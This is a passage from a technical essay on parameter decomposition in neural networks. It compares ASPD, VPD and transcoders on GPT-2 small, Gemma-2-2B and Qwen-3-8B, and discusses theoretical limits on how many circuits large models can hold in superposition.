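Here *x*_t is the matrix's input, and *u*_c and *v*_c are the writing and reading directions of subcomponent *c*. Training minimises the squared error between this output and the true output *Wx*_t, plus the error in reconstructing *r*_t. Auxiliary losses revive unused entries and organise the code. Because every subcomponent shares its switch with an activation feature, researchers can interpret the two together. Training also avoids passing the learning signal back through the later layers, which Cao and colleagues believe causes VPD's problems in deep models.

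They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder treated as a parameter decomposition. They used one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four text excerpts on which one subcomponent was active and a fifth from a different subcomponent, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Guessing gives a score of 0.20. To measure how precise edits were, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose a feature, and deleted the subcomponents that most affected it. They then divided the chosen feature's share of the total change in features by its share after deleting random subcomponents. A ratio of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

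| Method | Intruder score, GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B | Editing ratio, GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, attempts to tell VPD's subcomponents apart did about as well as random guessing. VPD's subcomponents also overlapped more than ASPD's. On Gemma, two VPD subcomponents shared on average 44 percent of the tokens on which either was active, compared with 3 percent for ASPD. When Cao and colleagues edited several features of Qwen at once, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8.

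The editing ratios overstate ASPD's precision. On Qwen, only 5.3 percent of the change from a single-feature ASPD edit fell on the intended feature. The transcoder's share was nearly the same, at 5.0 percent, but its ratio was lower because its random edits did better. VPD's share was 2 percent.

### How fair the comparison was to VPD

The GPT-2 matrix is the input matrix of the first layer's MLP, the Gemma matrix is an MLP output matrix in layer 13, and the Qwen matrix is an attention output matrix in layer 17. With only one matrix per model, the results can't separate the effects of model size, depth and matrix type. The appendix lists settings for running VPD on the whole of GPT-2 small, but the paper gives no results for it.

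The tuning is a bigger concern. Cao and colleagues used the same importance weight for VPD on all three models, although this is one of the settings that most need adjusting according to VPD's recipe. They also kept the number of adversarial steps at three, which Bushnaq and colleagues had used for four layers. They observed that their VPD runs often had far too many or far too few active subcomponents. They then tried automatically adjusting the importance weight towards an active count of 32. This version scored 0.20 on Qwen, so the wrong level of sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

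Cao and colleagues also repeated the intruder test while ignoring low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. With a threshold of 0.1, VPD's score on GPT-2 small rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with the transcoder, but it remained at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. When they also added ASPD's local loss to VPD, it scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen. They still call these components uninterpretable, which seems too harsh for scores clearly above chance, especially since the transcoder scored only 0.29 on Gemma.

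The paper doesn't report how well the VPD runs reproduced the models' outputs, which is what I would most like to know. In VPD's recipe, reconstruction under adversarial removal is the main sign that training has worked. If reconstruction was poor, the runs failed and their parts have no particular meaning. Good reconstruction would be more troubling for VPD, because parts that meet its requirements would be unreadable in larger models.

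When VPD's developers released it, they said parameter decomposition was more or less ready for use at scale. They were more cautious in their paper, where they listed larger models as future work and expected unforeseen problems. The comparison suggests this caution was justified, since a competent outside team followed the published method closely and could not get good results. VPD may still work on these models. The obvious next step is for its developers to tune it on the same three matrices, but they do not appear to have published such a run.

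### An active count chosen in advance

ASPD's parts are also useful beyond the benchmark. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and used the parts to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved. In one of these heads, ASPD found a query part that is active on names and a key part that is active on tokens following names. Deleting both from the original weights removed the head's usual attention pattern. The analysis started from the heads already identified, used a single prompt, and found no parts specific to "Mary" in the head that copies her name. It still describes the weights inside each head in more detail than the earlier work did.

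None of this is evidence of how few parts the model needs, because the number of active parts is a setting. In the decomposition of GPT-2 small, an average of 32 subcomponents per matrix are active at each token, or 2,304 across the model. The total of 442,368, or 6,144 per matrix, is also a setting. The number of independent parts is smaller than these figures suggest, because the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one code and the other three matrices share another. That makes 24 codes, in which an average of 768 entries out of 147,456 are active. Doubling the size of the codes would halve the active percentage without changing the network.

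When a method fixes the number of active parts, as APD does, the informative result is the reconstruction error at that number. Cao and colleagues don't report how well GPT-2 works when all its matrices run on only their 32 active parts. Small errors in 72 matrices could add up to a large one at the output. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that 32 parts per matrix are enough, let alone that they are the minimum.

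ASPD also drops the requirements that the parts sum to the weights and that idle parts be removable in every combination. Because each matrix ASPD decomposes is a single linear map, the parts can specialise on ever narrower groups of inputs without these requirements, like the transcoder in Braun and colleagues' thought experiment.

Cao and colleagues left out the two requirements because restoring them made the results worse. On Qwen, the transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when they added a loss for making the parts sum to the weights, and to 0.22 when they instead added a loss for random removal. Removing the corresponding losses from VPD had mixed effects. The lower scores may mean that 32 parts per matrix are readable only when training doesn't test whether the inactive parts can be removed harmlessly. But the losses may also have been poorly adapted to the transcoder,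 which uses the same direction to read its input and to decide whether a part is active. Cao and colleagues still think it is valuable for parts to be removable in every combination, and they leave combining this property with their method to future work.

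## What the counts imply for large models

For now, any claim about how many mechanisms a large model uses is an extrapolation from small ones. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an average token needed 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use. To conclude that a model thousands of times larger also computes each output with few parts, one has to accept three premises:

1. The counts describe the four-layer model and not just the settings of the method.
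2. Larger models have the same kind of structure.
3. The active count grows more slowly than the network.

The results on toy networks, and the four-layer decomposition's resistance to short adversarial searches, give the counts some support. But counting subcomponents overstates the number of mechanisms when one mechanism has a high rank, as the toy network with the identity matrix showed. It can also understate the number, since Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents served two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed along the reading direction and one when they pointed the opposite way.

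They also describe a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the neurons they start from or write to, and each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could count eight components instead of 64. Only the frequency penalty favours the correct total of 64. The active count is one either way, so it is safer to extrapolate than the total.

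Evidence that larger models have similar structure is mixed. Vigouroux and Sharkey found separable machinery for a memorised Python phrase in a 12-layer model. Cao and colleagues applied VPD to Gemma and Qwen, but the parts they obtained were mostly unreadable, perhaps because of poor tuning. Neither result shows how the counts change with model size.

The premise about growth has no direct evidence. Testing it would require fully decomposing several language models of different sizes with comparable settings. The toy networks can't substitute, because their counts mostly reflect how many functions researchers built into the task.

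### Projecting from one model

We can learn little about large models from one small model, as a hypothetical transformer shows. Suppose it has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and the same layout as the four-layer model. Each layer then has four attention matrices with 8,192² weights each and two MLP matrices with four times as many each. The network has about 64 billion weights in total, 2,276 times as many as the small model. The table scales up the small model's counts in three ways. The middle row scales them by the sum of the matrices' maximum ranks, which is 213 times as large as in the small model.

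| If the counts grow in proportion to | Total count | Active count |
|---|---|---|
| The number of matrices | 200,000 | 4,100 |
| The total rank of the matrices | 2 million | 44,000 |
| The number of weights | 23 million | 470,000 |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The rows differ by a factor of more than 100, and a single decomposition gives no reason to prefer any of them. The active and total counts may also grow at different rates. For example, the active count could stay near 205 while the total rose to 23 million.

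Even within the small model, a layer's size is a poor guide to how many subcomponents it uses. The four layers are equally large, but the number of subcomponents in use ranges from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. Most of an 80-layer network consists of middle layers, so the projection depends heavily on which of the four they resemble. The projection also doesn't account for training data, though a large model would probably learn more rare facts if it were trained on more varied text, even with the same number of weights.

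### How many circuits fit into the weights

Theoretical work on computation in superposition can at least limit the range of possible counts. Computing in superposition is much harder than storing features in superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity, and warns against comparing limits on overlapping directions, recoverable features and computable functions as if they were the same.

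Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to limit how many features a network can compute. Suppose a network must be able to compute any list of logical ANDs, each over two of 1,000 inputs, when its weights are set appropriately. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the weights must hold about 19 bits to specify one AND and about 19,000 bits to specify a list of 1,000. In general, computing *m* such features takes on the order of *m* log *m* bits. With a fixed number of bits per weight, a network of *n* neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features, although it could store exponentially many.

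The limit applies to any architecture, even if the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. That would favour the bottom row of the table, but only for a network that computes as many features as its parameters allow. Their construction, which nearly reaches the limit, also requires very sparse inputs. With *v* active inputs, the size of the network it needs grows by a factor that includes *v*2^*v*, which is about 10,000 when *v* is ten.

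Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how such computation can work. Each neuron receives a small random subset of the inputs and turns on when at least two of them are on. The average of the neurons that receive two particular inputs indicates whether both are on. Other inputs disturb some of these neurons, but if few inputs are active, the average stays close to the right answer. They show that, with added layers to clean up the remaining errors, a network of width *d* can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5.

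They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights computes all these ANDs in readable form. An observer could therefore read out many results that the rest of the network never uses. This is a good reason to require causal importance, not just readability, when counting mechanisms.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logic gates to small neural networks. They argued that storing *T* circuits of *n* parameters each, with *k* active at once, takes about *kTn* parameters, ignoring logarithms. In their construction a network may have more features than dimensions, but it can't have more distinct operations than weights. Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the errors grew too fast from layer to layer. A corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, gives this approximate upper limit:

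$$T_{\max}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}\right)$$

Here *D* is the width of the large network, *d* is the width of each circuit, *z* is the number of circuits active at once, and the tilde means that the formula omits logarithmic factors. The limit comes from noise. Active circuits leak signals into idle circuits that share their neurons, and from the second layer onwards the leaked signals return to the active circuits as errors. The typical error is proportional to

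$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}},$$

which has to stay well below the size of the signal. Keeping the worst errors small as well, and not only the typical ones, adds the other factor of *z*.

The construction assumes that few circuits are active, that an idle circuit outputs zero and is unaffected by small amounts of noise, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The limit may also fail if some circuits use the outputs of others as inputs, as they surely do in a language model.

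For a width of 8,192 and circuits four neurons wide, *D*²/*d*² is 4.2 million. The formula gives about 42,000 circuits when ten are active at once, but only about 420 when 100 are active, which is fewer than the 2,048 that would fit without sharing neurons. The total therefore falls as more circuits are active, and only a network with few active circuits gains from this kind of superposition.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected framework on networks with hand-coded weights. The framework worked where *T*(*d*/*D*)² was below 0.004. If that threshold held generally, a width of 8,192 would have room for about 16,800 four-neuron circuits, eight times as many as if circuits shared no neurons. The four-layer model's width of 768 would have room for 147, compared with 192 without sharing. The threshold comes from one artificial task, but it suggests that large models could use a form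 of superposition that small ones don't have room for, which would count against the premise that structure persists with scale.

Counting weights also helps choose between the table's rows. A rank-one piece of a square matrix of width 8,192 takes 16,384 numbers to specify, and a piece of an MLP matrix takes 40,960. The bottom row's 23 million pieces would have only about 2,800 weights each, so they would have to be much simpler than arbitrary rank-one matrices, for example because each involves few neurons or because many share directions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons. If the pieces instead used the full width, the weights could specify only about 2.4 million of them, close to the middle row.

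For the four-layer model, this calculation gives about 11,000 full-width parts, and the decomposition used 9,972. The agreement could easily be due to chance, because the count depends heavily on the importance weight. The calculation also assumes that the parts need the same numerical precision as the weights.

Theory also offers some support for slow growth of the active count. According to the survey, reading *k* active features accurately with a single linear map takes a width roughly proportional to *k*². Increasing the width from 768 to 8,192 would then allow only about 3.3 times as many active features per layer. With 20 times as many layers, the total would be about 65 times as large, far below the 2,276-fold increase in weights. More elaborate ways of reading sparse features need a width proportional only to *k*, which would allow a total about 213 times as large.

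But this applies only to networks that rely on superposition. A network could instead learn fewer features and use most of them on every input. Bushnaq and Mendel say it is unknown whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead networks to learn rarely active circuits, and Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features are sparse. So theory shows that sparse computation can be very efficient, but it assumes the sparsity that the decomposition experiments are meant to test.

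### Reasons to expect few parts, and objections

People who expect parameter decomposition to work on large models argue that different inputs need different machinery. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that a network may use mostly different parts for a picture of the Eiffel Tower and a picture of a cat. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that parts of a network often have no effect on a given input, because the activations have no component in the direction that some weights read, or because a neuron is off.

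They also argue that requiring parts to be removable in any combination prevents endless splitting, so the counts should stay stable when the method has more subcomponents available. The method works on MLP layers and also on attention layers, where transcoders have had difficulty. Attention matrices hold a third of the weights in the hypothetical transformer, and a count limited to MLP layers would omit them. These are good reasons to prefer this method for counting, but only the argument from different inputs is a reason to expect a low count.

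A more basic objection is that there may be no true mechanisms to count. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that their components can be called the network's true mechanisms only if one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. In a toy network, the task the designer chose suggests what the mechanisms are, but a large language model has no designer who could say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

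One reply is that the number of parts can be well defined even when the parts themselves aren't. In the same interview, the host Nathan Labenz described networks that arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that a rotation turns each day into the next. A rotation in a plane has rank two, so it takes two rank-one pieces to write it, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them and none is the true one. More generally, a network can have a short description for each input without that description being unique.

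This reply preserves the count but weakens claims about what individual parts do. If two equally good decompositions divide a model differently, a claim such as "this part stores that fact" may be true in one and false in the other. Edits provide a partial check on such claims, because we can test whether an edit has the predicted effect.

Another objection is that the important computation may be dense. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy model that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. The model's narrow hidden layer forces circuits to reuse neurons, and the paper argues that real models will very likely face similar bottlenecks. If so, their circuits might be spread over so many shared neurons that few circuits could be removed separately.

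*Circuits in Superposition 2* replies that a network with only one computing layer has none of the noise that appears from the second layer onwards. In preliminary experiments, toy networks with one such layer learned circuits that used few neurons only when the experimenter added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network. This evidence is weak because the networks were trained on squared error, which the post says is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition. Still, it suggests that dense circuits in shallow toy networks may not be typical of deep ones.

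Dense neuron activity is a weaker argument than it looks. About 20 percent of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time, far more than the construction in *Circuits in Superposition 2* would produce. But a pair of neurons can together compute

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which is constant at 0 for inputs below 0 and at 1 for inputs above 1. When *x* is 3, both neurons are active, and a small change in *x* has no effect. A network can therefore suppress noise while many of its neurons are on, and the share of active neurons says little about the share of active mechanisms.

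Some mechanisms are active at nearly every position. In the four-layer model, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent capture the general tendency to attend to the previous token. The method can evidently find such mechanisms, and a few of them add little to the count. But if one layer contained many mechanisms that were all active at every token, the method would have almost no basis in the data for separating them. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrower set of tasks could make this more common, because most outputs might then depend on mechanisms that are seldom needed for ordinary text.

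Studying millions of parts would be slow but not unreasonable for a large team. At one minute per part and 2,000 working hours per year, one person would need about 17 years to look at 2 million parts and about 190 years for 23 million. Bushnaq and colleagues already label subcomponents automatically. Adler and Shavit cite earlier work that extracted about twelve million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers who did it thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of a complete set. A low active count helps someone explain one output, because they can ignore nearly all the parts, but it doesn't help much in showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because the inactive parts matter too.

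### Parts and their interactions

A network may split into few parts per input and still be impossible for a person to understand. The 205 active subcomponents at an average token form

$$\frac{205\times204}{2}=20{,}910$$

pairs, and any of these pairs might interact. There are about 1.4 million groups of three.

Interactions between parts matter because the network has nonlinear functions. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and two parts each write 1 to it. Either part alone leaves the neuron at zero, but together they bring it to 1. The neuron computes a logical AND, which we could not learn from even accurate labels for the two parts. Both parts have a causal importance of 1 when both inputs are on, so the count of active parts is the same as it would be if they contributed independently to the output.

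Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way. If two parts write to unrelated directions, their outputs can pass through a layer without affecting each other. In one of the attention behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a query subcomponent that responds to certain forms of verbs such as "is" interacts with two key subcomponents. Together with one of these, the query subcomponent detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. A person can follow an explanation of that size, but it covers only one behaviour, which the researchers chose for close study.

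The number of weights also limits how many interactions a network can have learned separately. The 23 million parts in the bottom row of the table would form about 260 trillion pairs, or 4,000 for every weight. If each learned interaction needed its own weight, at most about one pair in 4,000 could have a learned interaction. *Circuits in Superposition 2* makes the related point in a footnote that when circuits feed into one another, the network's description length has to count their interactions as well as the circuits themselves.

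The remaining pairs can still affect each other by accident because their directions overlap. A network that works reliably has to keep most of this interference small, but the total over many pairs may not be negligible. Researchers need to test on each network whether an explanation can leave the interference out, by discarding the weak interactions and checking how closely the output still matches the original.

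If the active count rose to 4,100, as in the top row of the table, the network would be using only 2 percent of its parts, but each token would involve 8.4 million pairs. If even 1 percent of those pairs interacted, there would be 84,000 interactions, more than a person could follow for a single token.
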